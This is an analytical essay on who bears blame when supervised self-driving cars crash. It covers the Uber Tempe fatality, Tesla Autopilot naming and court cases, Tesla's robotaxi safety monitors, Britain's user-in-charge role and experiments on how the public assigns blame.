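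The software's delay before emergency braking ended 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for the permitted braking to prevent the collision. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. Vasquez started steering 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

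The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber's engineers had disabled it in self-driving mode because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. The braking system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

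A camera inside the car recorded where Vasquez was looking. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where investigators concluded she had put her personal phone. She glanced down 23 times in about the last three minutes before the crash, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. One lap earlier, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Her final downward glance began about six seconds before the impact and ended about one second before it.

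Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reported. But investigators who visited at the same time of night found that the streetlights lit Herzberg's path well enough and that nothing would have blocked Vasquez's view, although the dashcam video made the road look very dark. A police officer driving the same car spotted a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet away. The test was easier than the real situation because the officer was driving at 5 miles per hour and knew somebody would be there.

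The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The lower figure allows for the curve before the crash site, where drivers tend to watch their own lane. That figure looks cautious. The car came out of the curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from the crash site. A car travelling at 44 miles per hour and braking at 0.92 g stops in about 70 feet, so a driver could have waited more than two and a half seconds after the curve before braking and still stopped in time.

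### Who was at fault?

Officials reached several decisions about the crash, under different rules and for different purposes.

| Decision | Vasquez | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor's review, March 2019 | Left open | Not criminally liable |
| NTSB findings, November 2019 | Her failure to monitor was the probable cause | Poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and too little protection against complacency contributed |
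| Grand jury, August 2020 | Indicted for negligent homicide | No charge |
| Plea and sentence, July 2023 | Guilty of endangerment, with three years' supervised probation | Not a defendant |

The NTSB traced all of Uber's failings to an inadequate safety culture. It found that Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax supervision of the testing also contributed to the crash. The agency states that it does not assign fault or blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Its chairman at the time was Robert Sumwalt, the former airline captain who had promoted the title "pilot monitoring". He emphasised the company's role, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first.

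A prosecutor from another county reviewed Uber's role because the Maricopa County prosecutors had a conflict of interest, according to Engadget's *Uber backup driver charged with negligent homicide in self-driving accident*. Phoenix New Times identifies the prosecutor as Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County Attorney. The Maricopa County prosecutors then took their case against Vasquez to a grand jury. Vasquez pleaded not guilty in September 2020, as Fox 10 Phoenix's *Operator of self-driving Uber that struck, killed Tempe woman pleads not guilty* reported, and faced four to eight years in prison if convicted.

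She was eventually convicted of a much less serious offence. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) required her to pay restitution and left open whether the offence would count as a felony or a misdemeanor. It would become a misdemeanor only if she completed her probation, according to ABC15's *Back-up driver in deadly Uber crash pleads guilty to reduced charge*.

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter ten days after the crash, and later with her parents and son. The settlements did not involve a public finding of fault.

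The people who judged Vasquez did not always use Uber's title for her. When a police officer at the scene asked whether she was the driver, she replied, "I'm the operator." News reports often called her the "backup driver" or "safety driver". Announcing the indictment, County Attorney Allister Adel described "distracted driving" as an important issue. Armstrong & Getty's *Backup Driver Of Self-Driving Uber Pleads Guilty In Pedestrian Death Case* (2023) quotes Adel's successor, Rachel Mitchell, as saying after the plea that public safety must always be a driver's first priority, whatever technology the car has.

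Prosecutors held Vasquez to the standard of a driver even though her title was "operator." The word "driver" may not have made her position worse. Negligent homicide and endangerment are general offences that people can commit without driving, and the evidence about her phone would have hurt her case under any title. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide whether a person supervising a self-driving car owes the same care as a person driving an ordinary one.

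### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

The crash is a common example of a moral crumple zone, Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Much of the evidence supports this reading. Vasquez did not decide to disable the Volvo's emergency braking, delay the software's own braking or remove the second operator. According to former employees, managers wanted operators to "crush miles", and by late 2017 the fleet was covering 84,000 miles a week.

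Jonathan Barentine, who trained Uber's operators, told Wired that his colleagues in training had been very uneasy about the solo shifts before the crash. Five days before it, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers urging them to put a second operator back in each car. Another employee later phoned the lead detective, worried that Vasquez would take too much of the blame. He called Uber "very clever about liability as opposed to being smart about responsibility".

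Vasquez's lapse was also foreseeable. In 2013 Google let employees commute in its self-driving prototypes and told them to watch the road. Some typed on their phones, and others fell asleep. Google ended the experiment within weeks.

But Vasquez had more control than the Three Mile Island operators or the Therac-25 technicians, who could not see what was going wrong. She could have seen Herzberg through the windscreen and stopped the car with the brake pedal. She also knew that Uber prohibited phone use. Beltran, who had been fired for using a phone, rejected any comparison between his lapse and hers.

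The operator told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes.

The timing of the blame only partly fits Elish's expectation that crumple zones form mainly in the first days after an accident. At first, many experts criticised Arizona's lax rules, and Tempe's police chief said that the collision would have been difficult to avoid with either a human or a computer driving. Press attention shifted to Vasquez in June, when police released Hulu streaming records. Police concluded that the crash would not have happened if she had not been distracted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018). Public blame therefore followed evidence about her conduct, but the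 police had begun to treat her as a suspect much earlier. The chief suggested almost at once that Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against the operator, and the day after the crash, a search warrant for Vasquez's phone listed vehicular manslaughter.

Vasquez's lawyers disputed the most damaging claim, that she had been watching the show. Kratter and Morrison (2022) said in *Demand For Dismissal* that she had only been listening to it over Bluetooth, which they said Uber allowed. They had already asked a judge to send the case back to the grand jury, arguing that prosecutors had presented the evidence unfairly. The judge refused, and prosecutors told ABC15 that this had settled the matter. But refusing a new grand jury hearing did not establish that Vasquez had watched the show.

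The camera did not capture the phone, so the claim that she was watching television is based on the direction of her gaze and the streaming records. If the defence is right, she may deserve less blame than someone who was watching television at work. But either way, she was looking away from the road for about five of the six seconds before the crash.

Another objection, made in an analysis on the website Visual Expert, is that the NTSB contradicted itself in its finding of probable cause. The agency wrote that humans are very poor at monitoring automation and called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", yet it named her failure to monitor as the probable cause. The analysis also faults the police for ignoring evidence that people supervising self-driving cars perform worse than people driving ordinary ones. The two-to-four-second estimate was for an attentive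 driver, so an attentive supervisor might have needed longer.

The two statements in the NTSB report are compatible, since a lapse can be both predictable and the immediate cause of an accident. The point about slower reactions is a better defense of a supervisor who was watching the road and responded late than of one who was looking elsewhere. The criticism is stronger against the NTSB's ranking of the causes. If Uber's arrangements made such lapses likely, it is hard to see why the lapse should be the probable cause and the arrangements only contributing factors.

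Complacency may not fully explain Vasquez's behaviour either. Parasuraman and colleagues assigned their participants the tasks that competed with monitoring, whereas Uber had banned the activity that distracted Vasquez. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, nevertheless attributed her distraction to her long run of uneventful trips, and the other operators' lapses suggest that the conditions contributed.

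Vasquez is therefore an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone. Although she had little control over the system, she had a great deal over the last few seconds, and the NTSB identified causes well beyond her conduct. The concept fits the criminal cases better, because only Vasquez faced prison even though Uber's choices had removed several protections against this kind of lapse.

### From "vehicle operator" to "mission specialist"

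Uber stopped all road tests after the crash and closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. Route Fifty's *Uber Has Terminated Its Self-driving Car Operators In Pittsburgh* (2018) reported that Uber laid off about 100 operators in Pittsburgh that July and replaced their job with a new one, "mission specialist", whose holders would give developers more technical feedback. Uber told StateScoop that the new role required technically trained people who could work on both public roads and test tracks. Transport Topics' *Uber Lays Off Self-Driving Car Safety Drivers in Pittsburgh* reported that the former operators could apply and had priority.

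Tests on public roads resumed in December 2018 with many other changes, which the NTSB report describes.

| | Vehicle operator, March 2018 | Mission specialist, from December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Main duties in the driver's seat | Watch the road and log events | Watch the road |
| Checks on attention | Occasional review of videos | A chime after several seconds of looking away, and a report to a supervisor |
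| Driving limit | 10 hours | 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 |
| Phone policy | Part of a booklet | A separate document that each specialist signs |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off in self-driving mode | On |
| Maximum test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

The specialist in the passenger seat took over the logging and served as a second monitor. Training still lasted at least three weeks, but now included 30 hours of instruction and evaluation before a specialist could operate a test car. It covered distracted driving, fatigue, emergency manoeuvres and communication between the two specialists. Former operators who moved into the new role had to complete at least 30 more hours.

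If mission specialists did watch the road more closely, their new title would be among the least likely reasons. The chime sounds regardless of the person's title. A colleague in the next seat can notice an operator using a phone, and may also bring back the conversation that once kept operators looking ahead. Shorter shifts should help too, because vigilance declines quickly.

Uber was also looking for people with more technical expertise, so the specialists may have differed from the operators in ways that affected their attention. Anyone who took the job after March 2018 probably knew that an operator's inattention had contributed to a death and could lead to prosecution. That knowledge could have made them more careful even under the old title.

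Nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether attention improved. Crash counts would be a poor measure. Uber's cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in self-driving mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. A better measure would be how often staff looked away, which Uber could have compared because it had cameras facing them both before and after the redesign. But this comparison couldn't have isolated the effect of the title, because the rest of the redesign and the shorter, slower route could also have affected how often staff looked away.

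Comparing the 2017 and 2018 changes does not isolate the effect of the job title, because Uber never changed the title alone. In 2017 it changed the task and kept the title, and in 2018 it changed both.

There is also little reason to expect the title "mission specialist" to direct anyone's attention to the road. It suggests technical expertise and does not mention watching anything, whereas "pilot monitoring" names the duty that airlines wanted pilots to perform. The new title might make operators feel more respected, and perhaps more conscientious, but nobody appears to have tested that. The NTSB concluded that the second person and the real-time monitoring of attention had begun to address Uber's poor oversight, but it did not credit the new title with any of the improvement.

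## Tesla drivers who supervise, and Britain's "user-in-charge"

A Tesla owner who switches on the car's driver assistance takes on work similar to Vasquez's, but without the training and job title that Uber gave her. The car steers, accelerates and brakes, while the owner watches the road and steps in when it makes a mistake. Owners learn what this involves from the manual, the prompts on the screen and the name of the product, which for years was "Autopilot" or "Full Self-Driving".

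Engineers call these Level 2 systems. They control steering and speed, but the driver has to stay engaged and be ready to take over at any moment. At Level 3 the system does all of the driving, and the human only has to take over when prompted. At Level 4 the system needs no human in certain places or conditions. In engineering terms, a person using a Level 2 system is on the loop, since the car acts without waiting for approval, but in law that person is still the driver.

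Tesla's product names describe the machine, but people also infer their own job from them. "Autopilot" suggests that the car can manage by itself for a while. "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", the current name of Tesla's more advanced system, is harder to interpret because "Full Self-Driving" implies that nobody needs to drive, while "Supervised" implies a supervisor without specifying what the supervisor should do.

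### What drivers infer from a name

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, tested how the names of driver-assistance systems affect what drivers consider safe. Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, reported a nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 drivers. Each driver heard two randomly chosen names from a set of five real products and judged which activities would be safe while each system was running. The names were Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, Nissan's ProPilot Assist, and Traffic Jam Assist, which both Audi and Acura used. The interviewers did not mention the manufacturers or describe what the systems could do (*Some Drivers Still Oblivious About Automated Systems, IIHS Faults the Name Game*, The Truth About Cars, 2019).

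A larger share of people thought each activity was safe with "Autopilot" than with any other system. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*, 48 percent thought they could safely take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with 33 percent or fewer for each of the other systems. Six percent thought they could safely nap, compared with 3 percent for the others.

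About 800 people judged each name, and the names were randomly assigned, so this is some of the best evidence that a name alone changes what people think they have to do. But many respondents must have known that Autopilot was Tesla's, so some of the difference may come from the company's reputation or from videos of Tesla owners driving with no hands. The survey also measured opinions over the telephone, and someone who tells an interviewer that texting is safe might still watch the road in a real car.

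A study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a charity set up by the American motoring association, avoided the first problem by using invented names, and it tested people in a car. The researchers recruited 90 drivers from the Washington, D.C. area who had never used a Level 2 system, and all of them drove the same vehicle. As AAA described it, half were told the system was called "AutonoDrive" and received upbeat training about its capabilities and convenience. The other half were told it was called "DriveAssist" and received training that emphasized its limitations and the driver's responsibility.

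The AutonoDrive group was more confident in the system. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety found that many of the gaps between the groups persisted after participants drove the car, and some grew. A short drive on which nothing goes wrong gives people little reason to revise a mistaken belief about what the system would do in an emergency.

But the training changed along with the name, so the study can't show how much the word "AutonoDrive" contributed. The survey isolated the name but observed no driving. Together, they make it likely that a name that exaggerates a system's abilities leads people to expect less work for themselves. Neither recorded whether anyone missed a hazard because of the name.

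### The prosecution of Kevin Aziz Riad

On December 29, 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light at 74 miles per hour and hit another car, killing the two people in it. Kevin Aziz Riad, a limousine service driver, was at the wheel. Los Angeles County prosecutors charged him with two counts of vehicular manslaughter in October 2021. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported that he appeared to be the first motorist in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash with a partially automated system in use. Vasquez was indicted earlier, but she was testing a car for its developer.

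The charging documents did not mention Autopilot. Prosecutors treated Riad as they would have treated any driver who ran a red light at that speed, and they did not charge Tesla. A Tesla engineer testified that nobody had applied the brakes, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*. Failing to brake would suggest recklessness or incapacity in an ordinary car, but in a car that normally brakes for itself, it could also mean that the driver had stopped checking. The case therefore raises the question of complacency, although the charges did not.

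Riad first pleaded not guilty, then no contest, which let him accept a conviction without admitting guilt. He had faced more than seven years in prison. In June 2023 a judge instead sentenced him to two years of probation, 90 days of house arrest, 31 days of work service, 100 hours of community service, and a hospital and morgue programme, according to CarAdvice's *US driver in Tesla ‘Autopilot’ crash which killed two motorists avoids jail*. In December 2023 he was ordered to pay about $23,000 in restitution.

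That same month, after a two-year federal investigation, Tesla recalled more than 2 million vehicles to fix a defective system meant to ensure that drivers paid attention while using Autopilot (Fortune, 2023). A driver was therefore held financially responsible for failing to supervise in the same month that Tesla agreed to fix its system for making drivers supervise. The recall doesn't show that better monitoring would have prevented the Gardena crash.

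Legal experts saw the charges as a warning that drivers could not rely on such systems to control the car and might face prosecution if somebody died. *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (The Star, 2023) reported that the spouse of one of the victims blamed both Riad and Tesla. Only Riad was on trial, so the criminal court could not rule on Tesla's share of the blame. A civil jury can divide fault, as one did in 2025.

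### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and Benavides's family sued McGee and settled with him, then took Tesla to trial in federal court in Miami.

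Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of negligent misrepresentation and faulty manufacture against Tesla. The claims of defective design and failure to warn remained, according to the case database Midpage (2025). So although the jury heard a lot about the word "Autopilot", it never had to decide whether the word was a misrepresentation.

According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the plaintiffs argued that Tesla could have designed Autopilot differently, "starting with its name". They complained mainly about engineering, saying that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, checked their attention poorly, and did not make the car brake for a vehicle parked off the road. They also used a 2016 promotional video in which Tesla showed a car on Autopilot and told viewers that "the person in the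 driver's seat is only there for legal reasons", which describes a supervisor in name only. The footage later turned out to have been staged.

Tesla's answer was that McGee alone had caused the crash. Tesla (2025) set out the argument in a motion after the trial:

- McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, so he was controlling the speed himself.
- His hands were on the wheel for at least the last 20 seconds, more than a third of a mile.
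- He drove the road every week and had stopped at that sign dozens of times, always by braking himself.
- He agreed in court that it was his job to control the car and pay attention, including when Autopilot was on, and that he would not have crashed if he had done so.

Tesla's best argument concerns the accelerator. If McGee was setting the speed, then for those 20 seconds he was more like an ordinary distracted driver than a supervisor made complacent by automation. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* gives the opposing view, that McGee felt free to attend to his phone because Tesla's marketing had led him to believe Autopilot would prevent a crash.

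The fact that McGee's hands were on the wheel supports both sides' arguments. Tesla cited it to show that he was in control. But the car checked for attention by detecting hands on the wheel, so it registered him as engaged while he was feeling around for a phone. The circuit-board inspectors in Cymek and colleagues' study also looked busy by every available measure while they missed defects. Federal regulators later found a "mismatch" between Autopilot's weak checks on drivers and how freely they could use it. Tesla objected that this finding came five years after the crash, that only four car models had driver-facing cameras in 2019, and that only one, a hands-free Cadillac, restricted its system to approved roads.

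McGee's admissions may matter most for understanding the effect of a role label. Tesla used them to show that he understood his role, and on that evidence he did, but he still took his eyes off the road at 62 miles per hour. The car's own reminders had not changed his habits for good either. The plaintiffs pointed to a series of "strikeouts", when the car had locked him out of Autopilot for not keeping his hands on the wheel. A more modest product name would have given him no information beyond what he acknowledged in court, though people often acknowledge knowing things in court that they weren't thinking about while driving.

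On August 1, 2025, the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed roughly $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against the company, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million. McGee was no longer a defendant, so the jury couldn't order him to pay.

The same split of fault might have left Tesla owing nothing if McGee had sued. Most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers themselves, and in most states a driver found 67 percent at fault would collect nothing, as Marquette Law School pointed out. Benavides was a bystander, so Tesla's one-third share was enough to leave it with a nine-figure bill.

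It is also hard to know how much of the punitive award was for the system's design and name. Tesla complained that the plaintiffs had distracted the jurors with Elon Musk's predictions about self-driving, other accidents, and accusations that the company had hidden data from the crash. The accusations about hidden data had some basis. According to Electrek, the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, after a researcher recovered data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

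In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the evidence "more than supported" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Carrier Management, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and in July several outside parties filed briefs supporting it. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times Tesla's share of the compensation. The Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for business interests, argued that the punitive award violated Florida law and due process because Tesla's conduct had not been reprehensible (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also filed a brief, still listed the appeal as pending in August.

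### California's case against the names

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers in the state, challenged the names Tesla used in its marketing. It accused Tesla of misleading advertising, and its case did not depend on a crash. Tesla's advertising had described trips that would require no action by the person in the driver's seat. The DMV said the cars could not drive themselves when the advertisements appeared and still could not, according to Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*.

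Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the names for years, according to Electrek (2026). The administrative law judge was not persuaded and recommended suspending the company's licence to sell cars for 30 days. In December 2025 the DMV adopted the judge's conclusion that Tesla's use of "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" broke state law (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It gave the company time to correct its marketing before any suspension, with the deadline reported as either 60 or 90 days.

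Tesla complied by dropping "Autopilot" from its California marketing. It had already changed the other name to make clear that a driver must supervise. On February 17, 2026, the department confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that it would not impose a suspension.

Like the airlines' change to "pilot monitoring", the new name refers to the human's duty. Apparently no published study has examined whether drivers watch the road more with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" than they did with "Full Self-Driving Capability". A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because Tesla has revised both the driving software and its checks on drivers since 2023. As the software improves and errors become rarer, people tend to check less, whatever the feature is called.

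The added word could have a clearer effect in court. According to a summary by the legal publisher Quimbee, Tesla defended itself in Benavides partly by pointing to warnings in the owner's manual and prompts on the screen. By Tesla's own account, McGee had not read the warnings. A word in the product's name is harder to miss. The label that California wanted to protect consumers may therefore also help Tesla argue, after a future crash, that the driver knew they had to supervise the car.

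Buyers who say the old names misled them have had less success as a group. In 2026 Tesla asked the Ninth Circuit to decertify a class action over its self-driving claims, arguing that there was no proof that every member had seen the statement at issue, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. The court decertified the class that autumn.

### The monitor in the passenger seat

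When Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, an employee called a "safety monitor" rode in the front passenger seat. Hawkins reported for The Verge that in San Francisco the monitor sat in the driver's seat. Monitors in the two cities had the same title but very different means of preventing a crash.

The usual safety driver, like Vasquez, sits behind the wheel with a foot near the brake and can take over with either. The Austin monitor sat in the passenger seat and had a kill switch that could stop the car. The Next Web's *Tesla's Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* describes a monitor as someone who can grab the wheel, but even someone who can reach it from the passenger seat has no brake pedal and a poor angle for steering. Electrek called the arrangement Tesla's ordinary driver-assistance software with the supervising driver moved to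 the other seat. On that view, the monitor had the same task as a supervising driver but less power to carry it out.

The difference between the cities comes more from state rules than from engineering. California requires a permit before a company may test a car with nobody in the driver's seat. Texas had no comparable permit requirement, so Tesla could leave the seat empty and decide the monitor's role. Putting the employee on the passenger side also made the service look closer to driverless than putting one behind the wheel would have.

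The Austin monitors seem to have had responsibility without the means to meet it, as Gaube and colleagues warned. There is little evidence on how they would have been blamed. The cars had at least seven crashes between June and December 2025, according to *Tesla starts testing robotaxis in Austin with no safety driver*, but Tesla redacts so much from its reports to the federal government that outsiders can't tell whether a monitor was slow, powerless or not needed.

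Tesla has since removed most of these employees from its cars. Public rides without them began in January 2026, with a few unmonitored cars mixed in with the rest of the fleet. At first, some of the monitors followed these robotaxis in chase cars, where they could presumably watch but not reach the controls (The Drive, 2026).

By August 2026 the Austin service appeared to be running without monitors on board. Robotaxi Tracker, a crowdsourced project, logged 170 rides in 54 cars over two weeks, none with a monitor. The project records only the rides that users log, and its creator interned on Tesla's robotaxi team that summer, but riders posting online gave similar accounts. About 30 more cars were operating without monitors in Dallas and Houston.

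A person may still be supervising from an office. Remote operators can advise the car or authorise a manoeuvre, but Tesla does not disclose how often they do or how many cars each one covers. In August a passenger filmed a robotaxi creeping back and forth in front of a line of plastic posts and then driving through them. Nobody outside the company knows whether a remote operator approved the manoeuvre. If one did, that person had authority over the car but no public title, nearly the opposite of the Austin monitor's position.

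In September Tesla started carrying Austin passengers in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. A day later the federal regulator said it was evaluating the rollout (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*). Nobody in a Cybercab can plausibly be called its driver, so any fault must lie with the company, its remote staff or somebody outside the car.

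### Britain's user-in-charge

British lawmakers tried to settle the human's legal position before self-driving cars arrived. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a legal role, the "user-in-charge", for a person who is in a self-driving car and in a position to control it but is not controlling it. The role applies only while an authorised self-driving feature is switched on. During that time, the user-in-charge commits no offence that arises from the way the car is driven, such as speeding or running a red light.

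Responsibility for the driving moves to an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer. According to the law firm SHMA, every authorised car must have one, and its name goes on a public register. Cars that can travel without a user-in-charge, either empty or with only passengers, must also have a licensed operator to oversee the journey. Texas has left Tesla to decide who supervises its robotaxis and how much to reveal about that supervision, whereas the British scheme requires a named, licensed organisation.

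The immunity covers the manner of driving, including signals and lights, but not the driver's condition or qualifications, according to *Part 2 Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024). A user-in-charge who is drunk or has no licence can still be prosecuted. PACTS (2024), a parliamentary advisory group on transport safety, notes that the user also remains responsible for matters such as keeping the car roadworthy.

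The main exception is the "transition demand", a timed request from the car for the user to take control. The immunity lasts until the time runs out, then ends whether or not the user has taken over.

| Situation | Must the person watch the road? | Who answers for the way the car drives? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance such as Tesla's Level 2 systems | Yes | The driver |
| Authorised feature on, no demand | No | The self-driving entity |
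| Transition demand issued, time still running | The person must get ready to drive | The self-driving entity |
| Time has run out | Yes | The person |
| Feature that needs no user-in-charge | No | The self-driving entity, with a licensed operator overseeing the journey |

*Criminal responsibility for the manner of driving under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, in simplified form.*

The user-in-charge role is unusual because it removes a duty that people perform badly, which is watching for rare errors hour after hour. The user-in-charge only has to notice and respond to requests to take over driving. Under the Act, a car qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it, and the state must be satisfied that the car meets this standard before anyone can be its user-in-charge. The title changes the person's liability as well as their task.

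The user-in-charge scheme is weakest at the handover. A transition demand works like the autopilot standards that Elish criticised, because only the human can fail once the allotted time is up. Someone who has been reading for an hour could become the driver again in law before they understand a complicated junction.

The Act partly softens this problem by preserving the immunity after the user takes over, if the offence results from what the car did earlier and the user's own driving since then has met the standard of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. This could protect a user who takes the wheel a moment before a swerving car crosses into the wrong lane. Much will depend on what courts expect of a competent driver who took over two seconds ago. The Act also protects people who rely on an authorisation that has since been changed, suspended or withdrawn.

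None of this would have helped Riad or McGee, because their cars needed constant supervision and so could not have been authorised. A British court would have treated both men as drivers. Calling oneself a user-in-charge has no effect, because the status depends on the feature that is engaged. The Act does address the risk that drivers will misunderstand which kind of car they have. It creates offences for misleading marketing, as Net Zero Compare notes, and each authorisation must specify how the feature switches on and off and where it can operate, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

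The sections of the Act that define the user-in-charge and grant the immunity did not come into force when it received Royal Assent in May 2024. Ministers have to bring them into force through further regulations, and in June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. Until those sections take effect, a person behind the wheel in Britain can't claim the immunity, however much of the driving the car does.

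## Experiments on how the public blames drivers, overseers and operators

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act sets out who is legally responsible for how a self-driving car drives. Where no such rule applies, jurors and newspaper readers judge the person at the wheel for themselves, and a real crash can't show how much that person's role affected their judgment. In the Tempe crash, Rafaela Vasquez was working alone, had a phone with her and was testing the car for its developer, and nobody can rerun the crash with only one of those facts changed.

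Psychologists get around this with vignettes, short accounts of an invented accident. They write several versions that differ in one respect, such as whether the person was driving or monitoring. Each reader gets one version and rates how much each party is to blame, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. Because the versions are assigned at random, a difference in average blame that is too large to be luck must come from the feature that changed. Researchers often express the size of this difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual answers. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

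### Primary and secondary drivers

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, described cars with two drivers. The primary driver's job was to drive, and the secondary driver's was to monitor the primary driver and step in after an error. Either driver could be a human or a machine. A car with a machine as primary driver and a human as secondary resembles a Tesla on Autopilot. The reverse resembles Toyota's Guardian system, which can override the person driving.

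In most of the stories, the car killed a pedestrian it could have avoided. In some, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver swerved into the pedestrian. In others, the primary driver headed for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to swerve away, so both made a mistake.

When only one driver erred, readers blamed that driver more than the other, by about 64 points in the first study and 58 in the second. Whether the driver who erred was a person or a machine made no reliable difference. When both erred, readers blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine in each study. This gap arose because readers blamed a machine less when its partner was human. They gave a machine acting as primary driver a blame score of 68 when the secondary driver was also a machine, but 57 when the secondary driver was human.

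| Study | People | Extra blame for being human | Extra blame for being the secondary driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | 16.9 | −1.8 |
| 2 | 382 | 17.5 | −6.8 |
| 3: one death or five | 389 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 4: news article | 375 | 10.7 | −0.1 |
| 5: news article, representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

*Points out of 100 when both drivers erred. The first three studies combine ratings of blame and of causal responsibility.*

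The human received significantly more blame in all five studies, but the size of the gap varied widely. It was smallest, at 2.6 points, in the fifth study, which had the largest and most representative sample. In that study, 33 of 40 demographic subgroups blamed the human more, but the gap was slight and much smaller than a reader would expect from the paper's title.

The last column is more relevant to the effect of a role. Moving from primary to secondary driver changed blame by less than seven points, and the direction varied between studies. Readers judged a driver who failed to correct an error about as harshly as one who made it. This may be because the primary driver contributed more to the crash but the secondary driver had the last chance to prevent it. The public probably won't be much more lenient toward people who miss something after they move from driving to monitoring.

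### Drivers with little chance to react

The human drivers in those stories could have swerved in time. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) examines a driver with a worse chance of avoiding a crash. In the story, a partially automated car drives itself without trouble for a long time, then meets a situation it can't handle and asks the driver, Robyn, to take over immediately. Robyn fails to do so, and the car crashes.

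The researchers recruited 250 people and gave each of them one of five versions. Robyn was paying full attention in one version. In the others, Robyn was looking for a podcast, reading news articles, thinking about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

Readers understood that distraction made Robyn, the driver, less able to respond. The published regression coefficients imply that they rated a distracted Robyn about 46 points lower than an attentive one for awareness of the situation and about 35 points lower for ability to take control, but about 13 points higher for responsibility. Robyn's responsibility rating averaged about 80 out of 100. In the researchers' model, the manufacturer's rating was about 56 points lower than Robyn's, and the car's was about 65 points lower.

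It made no significant difference whether Robyn had chosen to do something else or had drifted into a daydream. The length of the lapse made no significant difference either. However, in the published description, the long daydream lasted "a few seconds", the same as the short one, so the comparison of lengths may not have been a fair test.

Beckers and colleagues call this mismatch a "culpability gap". They argue that a driver's responsibility should fall along with the ability to avoid the crash, especially since automation makes drivers less alert. That argument is weak for the Robyn who was reading the news, because people who make themselves unable to respond, such as drunk drivers, usually can't use that as an excuse. It is stronger for the daydreamer, because people don't decide to let their minds wander and long spells of supervision encourage it.

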